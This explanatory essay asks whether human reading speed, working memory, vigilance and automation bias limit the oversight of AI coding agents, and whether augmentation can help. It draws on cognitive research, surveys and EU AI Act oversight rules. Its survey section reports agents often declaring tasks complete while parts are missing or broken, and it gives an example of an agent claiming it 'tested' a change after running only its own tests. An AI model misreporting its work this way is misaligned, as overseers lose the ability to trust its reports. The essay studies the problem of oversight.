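# Human cognitive and sensory limits in overseeing AI-assisted systems, and whether augmentation can overcome them

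## The question, and the argument from limited human bandwidth

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping a person able to follow what an AI system does, judge it and correct it. Laws, company policies and AI product designs rely on it. Human overseers read, remember and decide at about the same speed as people did two generations ago, while the systems they oversee do more work every year. Since at least 1960, researchers have asked whether technology could make people capable enough to keep up. This has become a practical question for anyone who supervises AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps without instructions for each one.

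Suppose a developer runs five coding agents on different parts of a program. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of support for developers who run several agents at once, cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. (A token is a word or a fragment of one, so the reading rate is roughly 240 English words a minute.) At those rates, the developer would need six to nine hours to read what one agent writes in an hour, and 32 to 44 hours, or about a working week, to read what all five write. Actual output is lower because agents pause to run tests and wait for other programs, but checking code for mistakes is also much slower than reading prose.

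Few developers try to read everything their agents write. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites work reporting that experienced developers steer agents mostly by writing instructions, approving a plan before the agent starts, and testing the result. Whether this counts as oversight depends on what oversight requires.

### The parts of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people "monitor, validate, intervene in, or override" what an automated system does. For agents, it is useful to add directing to that list, because the person who supervises an agent usually also gave it the job. Oversight then has four parts: following (knowing what the system has done and is doing), understanding (grasping this well enough to judge whether it is right), directing (setting the system's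 goals and limits), and intervening (stopping the system, overruling it or repairing what it did).

A person can have some of these without the others. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent as the main developer of a working healthcare platform that she could not have built alone. She directed the project and left the programming and code review to agents. The same paper cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but lowered their comprehension of the code, and most of the advantage vanished when they had to extend the program without the agent.

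People can also follow an agent's work without understanding it. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) could open every file their agents had written, but they had become so removed from writing the code that even simple faults were hard to trace. When a developer asked an agent to fix one problem, the agent might change other parts of the code too, so the developer felt obliged to review everything again. The amount of reading therefore grows with the number of corrections as well as the size of the program.

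Intervening needs the least information of the four, since anyone can press a stop button. Knowing when to press it is harder, and so is pressing it in time, because an agent that deletes a file or moves money has already acted by the time anyone reads the log. A limit on how fast people read therefore strongly affects following, affects understanding less directly, and hardly affects the bare ability to stop a system.

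European Union law already describes an overseer with most of these abilities. Article 14 of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, covers "high-risk" systems, a class that includes certain AI used in employment, education and law enforcement. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must reach its users in a form that enables its human overseers to do five things:

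- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

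The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five. For remote biometric identification, the Article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For other uses, it specifies neither the number of overseers nor their pace of work. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision point.

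None of this binds anyone yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems already on the market at the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published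 standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for human oversight.

### Augmentation and its history

Augmentation is any technology that lets a person perceive, think, decide or act beyond their unaided ability. This definition covers both notebooks and brain implants, so it helps to sort the technologies by what they change.

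Some augmentations widen the channel to the person, such as a device that adds a new sense, or a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or delivers signals to it without using muscles or sense organs. Drugs and electrical stimulation aim to improve the person's own capacity, such as attention or memory. Better displays change how information reaches the person without changing the person. For example, a screen might group a thousand events into ten that a trained overseer can take in. An overseer can also hand part of the judgement to a machine, as when a second AI reads the first one's code and reports only what looks wrong. This is the hardest case to classify as augmentation, because an assistant that chooses what the overseer sees has already made part of the decision.

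The idea that machines should make up for limited human bandwidth is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", though he granted that their nervous systems have very many channels active in parallel. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours on calculations to put six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He proposed that computers take over the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set goals, frame hypotheses, evaluate results and handle the very improbable situations for which the machine had no routine.

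Licklider admitted that a sample of one proved little, but his division of labour has lasted, and it is roughly what a developer with a team of agents hopes for. In 1960 a large computer was too fast and too costly for one person, so Licklider wanted many users to share it. A developer with five agents has the reverse problem, because one person has to be shared among several machines. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably come to dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the interim might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

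In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart started from the same limits but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He argued that people take in information through limited senses and act through limited muscles, and that complex situations are always too much for them to inspect directly. They can still solve complex problems, he explained, because their culture gives them four means of breaking a large problem into steps small enough for a human mind: artifacts (tools, including computers), language, methodology and training. He therefore proposed improving the trained person and these means together, as one system. Making a basic task easier could also make more complex work possible. For example, a machine that made it easy to copy and rearrange text would let a writer keep more complicated trains of thought in order, and the writer would then adopt methods of work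 that had been impractical before.

Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined the aim of augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, "gain comprehension to suit his particular needs" and derive solutions. The phrase "to suit his particular needs" is important for oversight because an overseer may need to understand much less than everything the system did.

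Elon Musk, a co-founder of the implant company Neuralink, later described the older worry as a bandwidth problem between people and AI and said a direct connection to the brain could ease it.

### The argument

The case against human oversight at scale has four premises.

1. A person can take in and act on only a small, roughly fixed amount of task-relevant information.
2. Good oversight needs an amount of information that grows with what the system does.
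3. AI makes systems do far more.
4. No augmentation closes the gap while leaving the judgement with the person.

Therefore, beyond some scale, people cannot oversee these systems.

Discussions of this argument use "bandwidth" for three different quantities. Interface capacity is how much signal a device can record from a person or deliver to one, whether or not the person can use it. Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person turns information into choices that matter to a task. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice between equally likely answers, and one prominent estimate of human throughput is about 10 bits per second. The third quantity is how much an overseer needs to know. An implant might multiply interface capacity without raising throughput, and a person with modest throughput might still be an adequate overseer if they need to know only a modest amount.

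Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the need for information in premise 2 grows with the system's work. Let C be the relevant information a person can use in an hour, and R(s) the amount that good oversight needs when the system does s units of work in that hour. Oversight fails when R(s) exceeds C. If the need rises in proportion to the work, so that R(s) = ks with k constant, the limit is s = C/k. An augmentation that doubles C then doubles the amount of work one person can oversee, but a system whose work grows tenfold soon exceeds that amount. If the need rises only with the logarithm of the work, so that R(s) = k log s, the limit is exponential in C, and doubling C squares it. If R(s) levels off below C, there is no limit. Premise 2 is only that the need grows, but the conclusion requires that it keep growing until it exceeds what an augmented person can use.

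Each premise has opponents. Some people dispute premise 1 because they expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reject that objection. They also question the word "fixed", but because they hold that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives reasons to reject premise 2. On this account, a supervisor of hundreds of agents can focus limited attention where it matters most, with rules for when an agent must stop and ask, while a small trusted mechanism outside the agent blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent proposes. Someone who doubts premise 3 would say that volume is a poor measure of work and that much of what agents write is padding.

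Premise 4 has the most varied opposition. *Technology to Augment Humans*, an undated and unsigned web page, asserts without argument that augmentation, from better interfaces to brain-computer interfaces, can "enable greater oversight". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a more specific plan, in which automated monitoring picks out the cases that deserve human attention and a named person still makes the final decision. *The End of Code Review* (2026) accepts that human review cannot keep up with AI-written code, and proposes replacing human reviewers with agents. That would clear the review backlog, but it would remove the human judgement that the other proposals try to keep.

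### How much more systems now do

Premise 3 is the least disputed of the four, and the evidence from late 2026 mostly supports it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a study of practitioners by Lyu and colleagues, in which one participant reported that a week's commits (saved changes to a program) had grown from a few hundred lines before coding agents to between 10,000 and 20,000 after. Another participant described proposed changes piling up because agents produced them faster than people could review them. These are two people's accounts, and lines of code are a crude measure because a longer program doesn't necessarily do more.

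The developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reported more mixed experiences. Of those who gave an answer, 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload, and 72 per cent said that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Overload alone does not easily explain these results. Yet 59 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58 per cent said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. The two results are compatible if agents remove most of the labour and what remains is largely checking. That checking is necessary, because 41 per cent said that agents often declared a task complete while parts were missing or broken, and 39 per cent said that agents often produced output that was plausible but wrong. The sceptic about padding also has some support, because 41 per cent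 reported that agents often over-engineered their solutions.

All of these figures come from software, where output is easy to count, and they measure production far better than they measure oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that when practitioners report large volumes of code passing through human checks, the volume alone does not show how deeply anyone reviewed the code, how many defects escaped, or whether the check ever changed a verdict.

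## How much a person can take in, hold and attend to

Premise 1 is that people can use information only at a low and roughly fixed rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates this rate at about 10 bits per second, based on measurements spanning most of a century, including laboratory reaction-time tests, memory contests and computer games. The estimate's implications for an overseer depend on how Zheng and Meister calculated it.

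### How to measure a rate from behaviour

Just as one bit settles a yes-or-no choice, three bits settle a choice among eight equally likely options, because three yes-or-no questions can tell eight apart. A choice carries less information when some options are likelier than others, because an observer could often have guessed it. The standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

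Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a in the next second, and the sum runs over all possible actions.

Entropy alone would overstate how much a person does, because it would also count blinks, yawns, twitches and the endless variations of a single movement that fine enough instruments could distinguish. Zheng and Meister therefore count only the differences that matter to a task. For a typist, they count which key is struck but ignore whether the stroke took 91 or 92 milliseconds. The information is I = H(A) − H(A|C), where H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions and H(A|C) is the uncertainty left for an observer who knows the whole context C, including the task. If a typist copies a manuscript without errors, H(A|C) is zero because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

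An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters per word is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that its entropy is only about 1 bit per character, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 4.75 bits, and the rate would be nearly 48 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random characters. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister explained that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

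The same method gives figures of a similar size for very different activities, as Zheng and Meister's survey shows.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits recalled after five minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Reacting to a light | Pressing the right key for one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
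| Moving the arm between targets | Best performance over short bursts | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 5.5 seconds before a blindfolded solution | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck | 52 cards in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Letters taken in at each pause of the eyes | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings | Objects named after a half-second view | 30–50 |
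| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

Reaction-time experiments are the most direct evidence that people process information at a measurable rate. In 1952, the psychologist W. E. Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up. He used between two and ten lamps. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling added about the same delay. We would expect this pattern if people process information at a constant rate.

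Blindfolded cubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory, helps to separate perception from movement. A recent record was 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits during inspection, or 11.8 per second. Solving took about as long as inspection, whereas it should have taken much longer if slow hands were the obstacle. Speed cards, a contest in memorising a shuffled deck, helps to test whether having to store the information slows people down. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds. Recall did not begin until five minutes after the deck first appeared, yet the competitor took in information at least as fast as in the cube inspection.

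The highest figures in the table are less reliable than the rest. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech measures the information in the sounds, including much of the redundancy of language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 bits per second at the level of words. The range for reading assumes that the eyes take in seven to nine new letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, or about 340 to 540 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which at 1 bit per character is about 20 bits per second. The drawings experiment showed people 16 objects for half a second, and most named two. If each name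 is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, two names carry 20 bits. Dividing by half a second gives 40 bits per second, but this leaves out the time people took to say the names.

So "10 bits per second" is best read as an order of magnitude, between 5 and 50 depending on the task. That is precise enough for premise 1. If an overseer's need for information grows in proportion to the system's work, then ten times the work requires ten times the information, and even a fourfold difference in rate would not offset that.

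Most of the table also describes champions, professionals and people at their best. Zheng and Meister note that people rarely perform at capacity outside skilled work and competition, so an overseer on an ordinary day is probably well below these figures. Choosing exceptional people would not help much, since the table already includes champions. The best evidence for a real outlier is a 1970 report of one person who could mentally merge two random-dot patterns seen on different days. Each pattern had 10,000 dots and was shown for two minutes, which would require a rate of roughly 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister know of no later study that supports the report.

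### The senses are not the narrow point

Far more information reaches the eyes than a person uses. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell that serves daylight vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this before it leaves the eye, and the optic nerve can carry perhaps 100 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister compare roughly a billion bits per second at the senses with 10 in behaviour, a ratio of 100 million to one, which they suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

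Other estimates of the input are lower. Xie and Alanwar report an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the human retina, which other researchers scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. *Vision* (2025) compares about a megabyte per second leaving the retina with the roughly 40 bits per second that people can recognise, a ratio of about 200,000 to one. Estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of several hundred, but on any of them the bottleneck is in the brain, not the eye. A sharper screen, or an implant that delivers more signal, therefore adds to input that already far exceeds what a person can use.

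Nobody knows what causes the limit, though a shortage of brain cells seems unlikely. Zheng and Meister point out that AlexNet, an early image-recognition program, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, about the number of real ones in a few square millimetres of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The brain would have room for many such recognisers side by side, yet people seem to think about one thing at a time. One explanation is that nervous systems evolved to steer a single body, which can make only one move at once, and that human thought took over the same machinery. Even if this is right, it does not identify what in the brain enforces the limit. Meister told Scientific American that the inability to run many thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery". The evidence for the word "fixed" in premise 1 is therefore that nobody has exceeded the limit by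 much, and no known mechanism rules out doing so.

### The objection from movement

Two neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied to Zheng and Meister in a 2025 Comment, *The Brain Works at More than 10 Bits per Second*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control uses most of the nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord, and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Someone walking across rough ground constantly adjusts muscles throughout the body without deciding to.

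The disagreement is partly about what to count. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains the 10-bit figure with the example of solving a Rubik's cube. A skilled solver chooses which face to turn, or which practised sequence to use, only a few times a second. Each turn also involves placing the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting by touch, but these movements all serve a single choice, so Zheng and Meister's method counts no extra bits for them. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski would count that control as information processing too.

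Measured information rates are higher when researchers count the details of a movement. In *Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements*, Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues (2013) recorded a ballet dancer who performed a sequence and then repeated it as exactly as possible. They removed whatever was predictable from the previous moments of the movement, allowed for joints that move together, and calculated how much information the two performances shared. A segment of one dance came to around 160 bits per second, compared with the 3.7 to 4.9 that earlier work had found for pointing with a computer mouse. The result is sensitive to small errors. In one test, adding noise equivalent to about half a millimetre at the dancer's toe halved it. The movements were also deliberate and well rehearsed, so the study did not measure unconscious control. The dancer was reproducing detail learned beforehand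 rather than making 160 bits' worth of new choices every second.

For oversight, the objection matters most when a person steers a vehicle or robot by hand, because 10 bits per second is a poor guide to what the body can do there. It matters much less when a person is judging whether a loan refusal was fair or a program change is safe. Sauerbrei does not dispute the figure for that kind of work, and told The New York Times (2024) that the case for conscious tasks was "airtight".

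Jiang raises a different doubt. All the estimates come from behaviour, so they cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows in what people do. This matters for judgement because the cube and card results put a limit on how quickly a person can take in new facts, but provide little evidence about how much a person can do with facts already in memory.

### Working memory and the size of a chunk

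A rate also leaves out how much a person can keep in mind at one time, which psychologists call working memory capacity. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, the psychologist George Miller (1956) observed that people can repeat back about seven items from a list they have just heard. The number changes little with the kind of item, even though a word carries far more information than a binary digit. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of items, which he called chunks, and not by the number of bits.

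Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, argued that seven is too high an estimate of short-term memory capacity. People can recall more items by silently rehearsing a list or joining neighbouring items into groups. When experiments prevent this, for instance by presenting too much too quickly, people hold about four chunks, with a range of three to five.

Practice can make each chunk much larger. Miller described how people learn to recode binary digits. Someone who has learned to hear 101 as "five" and 110 as "six" can store 18 binary digits as six ordinary ones. With longer groups, a trained colleague of Miller's could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised remembering spoken digits for more than 230 hours over about 20 months and raised his span from 7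 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and stored groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the record for a mile. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six. He had learned a better code for digits, but the number of chunks he could hold had hardly changed.

Xie and Alanwar note that chess masters recall a board in chunks that novices lack. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon found that most of the masters' advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, because the familiar patterns were gone.

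This makes premise 1 harder to apply to experts. A programmer who recognises 20 lines of code as a standard way of retrying a failed request can hold all 20 as one chunk, with room for three more. A newcomer may have room for only three or four of the lines. The two have roughly the same working memory, but the programmer can reason about a much larger piece of the system. This advantage depends on the code following patterns the programmer knows. Even an expert has to work in stages or on paper when a fault involves six or seven chunks at once.

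### One thing at a time

When a person has to make two decisions at nearly the same time, the second is delayed, an effect called the psychological refractory period. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it was high or low, and also sees a letter and presses a matching key. Both answers are quick if the letter appears a second after the tone, but if it appears a twentieth of a second after, the answer to the letter comes a few tenths of a second late. The two tasks use different senses and different muscles, so the delay must arise somewhere between perception and movement. Harold Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, argued that people can perceive two things or make two movements at once, but can choose only one response at a time. Zheng and Meister treat the delay as evidence that central processing is strictly serial.

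People may not be strictly limited to one task at a time. Schumacher and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, found that after enough practice some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay. But those tasks had fixed rules, such as pressing a particular key for a particular position on a screen, and an overseer's decisions are rarely so routine. In more complex activities, people still go one step at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all together would be a great advantage. Similarly, people at a party can pick one conversation out of the noise but cannot follow all of them.

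A delay of a few tenths of a second hardly matters to someone who reviews code for an hour. It matters more that attending to one agent takes attention away from the others.

People can do better when they only need to know where things are. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets*, found that people could track up to five of ten identical crosses moving at random, with more errors as the number of targets rose. The number people can track depends on speed, though for a while it looked like another fixed limit of about four. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How Many Objects Can You Track?*, found that people could follow up to eight objects if they moved slowly, and only one if they moved fast enough. For this kind of attention, at least, a faster system reduces the number of things a person can follow even if the number on the screen stays the same.

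People who are paying attention to one thing can also miss another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one experiment (Simons and Chabris, 1999, *Gorillas in Our Midst*), people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players, and about half didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) describes a similar experiment with experts. Twenty-four radiologists scrolled through the stacks of images that make up chest scans, searching for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last case, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24, or 83 per cent, did not report it, although an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location. Expertise helped a little,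 since none of the people without medical training who took the same test saw the gorilla.

Radiologists can also miss abnormalities that, unlike the gorilla, matter to the patient. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer*, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists to check chest scans for lung cancer. The last scan also contained a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across, and 66 per cent of the radiologists missed it. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, and only 3 per cent missed the tumour. More experienced radiologists were no more likely than others to notice it.

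The failure in both studies happened during active, skilled work, so it is a separate problem from the decline of attention over a long watch. The contrast between 66 and 3 per cent suggests that what an overseer notices depends heavily on what they are asked to look for. Someone who checks an agent's code only for security holes may read a function that deletes the wrong records without noticing the error, and a log that records the reviewer opening the file would not reveal the miss.

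People are also poor judges of what they have missed. Zheng and Meister explain that people feel they see a whole scene in detail because detail appears wherever they point their eyes, although their vision is much coarser a few degrees away from the centre of gaze. According to *Vision*, people also underestimate how often they shift their gaze, typically reporting no more than 10 or 20 shifts a minute when they make about three a second.

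### Few bits, large consequences

The entropy of a decision depends on how probable the alternatives are, not on the stakes. Suppose a reviewer must decide whether a new version of a hospital's record system may go live. The answer is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit. If the reviewer approves 95 per cent of such requests, the answer carries less than 0.3 bits on average, because it is usually easy to guess. A wrong answer could still leave doctors without their patients' records.

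Throughput is therefore a poor measure of how many matters a person can decide. At 10 bits per second, a reviewer could in principle give ten yes-or-no verdicts a second, or 36,000 an hour. Nobody can judge software at that speed, because nearly all the work is finding out what the new version does and thinking about what could go wrong. A reviewer who spends an eight-hour day reaching one sound verdict has an output of about 0.00003 bits per second, and nobody would call that a failure of oversight. A low rate limits how many distinctions a person can make in a given time, but it does not by itself limit how important or abstract they are.

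A short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the background. An engineer who hears a colleague say "the cache is stale" (meaning that the system is serving an old copy of some data) may know at once which part has failed, why users see yesterday's figures and what to try first. The sentence has only 18 characters, or roughly 18 bits at the usual rate for English. Jiang argues that the speakers already share a language, a history and an object of attention, so the words only need to point to that background and update it. Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook that the speaker and listener both own, in which each word is an index to content already in the listener's head. They describe an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly had to identify the same abstract figures. One description began as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms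 out in front" and was shortened over several rounds to "the ice skater".

Short messages fail when the sender and receiver attach different meanings to the same words, and people often don't notice the difference. In research that Xie and Alanwar cite, 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin", and each assumed that the others shared their own. Similarly, when an agent reports that it has "tested" a change, the overseer may think the whole program ran correctly, when the agent ran only the tests it had written itself.

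An expert's codebook also takes a long time to build, because the expert has to learn its entries at the same low rate. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who absorbed information at the perceptual limit day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The engineer who understood four words about a cache had spent years learning what they meant. A new kind of fault has no entry in the codebook yet, so someone has to describe it in full.

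## Watching for rare failures, and losing the skill to catch them

The limits described so far apply to people who are alert and have something to find. Someone who oversees a reliable system spends most of the day looking at things that are fine, and people are bad at this kind of watching. The amount of information an overseer can use in an hour (C in the earlier argument) therefore depends on how long they have been watching and how often something goes wrong. It may also depend on how recently they did the work themselves.

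### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that these observers were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

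Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. About once every two minutes the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Detections fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Across many kinds of task, it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

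The loss is temporary. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that participants who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered fully. Others improved sharply when a telephone message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. It made no difference to warn people beforehand to expect more signals while an aircraft crossed a supposed danger zone.

Later experiments suggest that fast machines are especially hard to watch. According to the National Academies chapter, when harmless events arrive more often, people detect fewer signals and their detection declines more steeply over time, even if signals make up the same share of events. In one experiment, the performance of people watching three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. In other experiments, with 6 to 36 sources of signals, performance declined little or not at all over several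 hours, but people missed many signals throughout.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or may become more reluctant to report a signal when unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of signals that the watcher reports, F is the share of harmless events that the watcher reports as signals, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose detections fall from 85 to 75 per cent during a watch. If false alarms also fall, from 5 to about 2.2 per cent, d′ stays at 2.7 and the watcher has only become less willing to report. If false alarms stay at 5 per cent, d′ drops to 2.3 and the watcher has become worse at telling signals from harmless events.

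Early experiments found each of these patterns. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, considers a third explanation, that people look away or start thinking about something else. When they do, correct reports and false alarms both fall, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two patterns. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a cautious watcher might respond to different instructions, while someone who has stopped looking needs a rest or an interruption.

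### When failures are rare

In Mackworth's test, only about one pointer movement in a hundred was a signal, and rare things are easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in artificial baggage-screening images. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

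If a reviewer checks 1,000 of an agent's actions, of which 10 are bad, and misses 30 per cent of the bad ones, seven are stopped and three are approved. This is still useful, as it cuts the share of bad actions among those that go ahead from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Assuming no false alarms, the reviewer makes the right decision 99.7 per cent of the time. But a reviewer who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right 99 per cent of the time, so an employer who measured only how often reviewers were right could hardly tell the two apart.

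People can miss a particular kind of failure even more often when it is extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

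If reviewers missed bad actions at the rates these players missed items, a tenfold cut in an agent's bad actions would barely reduce the number that get through. If one action in 100 were bad and reviewers missed 8 per cent of the bad ones, 0.8 bad actions in every 1,000 actions would get through. If one in 1,000 were bad and reviewers missed 73 per cent, the figure would be 0.73. This is only an illustration, because the rare items in the game may also have been harder to recognise, and judging an agent's action usually takes more thought than spotting an object in a picture.

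Several causes probably contribute to the effect. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. In some laboratory tasks they also get used to pressing the "absent" key, and press it too quickly even when a target is there. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether mind wandering also contributes. They had 60 people each make 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. Accuracy was lower when people said their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the effect of rarity. However, the measure of mind wandering relied on self-reports. If the result holds up, mind wandering explains many of the misses caused by both rarity and long watches.

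### When the machine is usually right

An overseer often sees the machine's judgement along with the case, which can make errors harder to catch. Automation bias leads people to accept the machine's wrong answers. A related problem is complacency, in which people check less carefully because the machine has seldom failed, and so miss problems that trigger no alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.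 The experiment shows that expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Real systems make far fewer errors than this simulated one, so the experiment does not show how often the bias causes harm in a clinic.

An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and used cases chosen to contain many errors.

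People may be responding to advice in general, since physicians did about equally badly when researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert. Training does not fully protect against wrong advice either. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial could not show whether it helped. These results don't show that people do worse overall with AI, and Sánchez also reports large trials in which doctors detected more cancers and precancerous growths with AI support. The danger lies mainly in the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the ones an overseer is there to catch.

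### The ironies of automation

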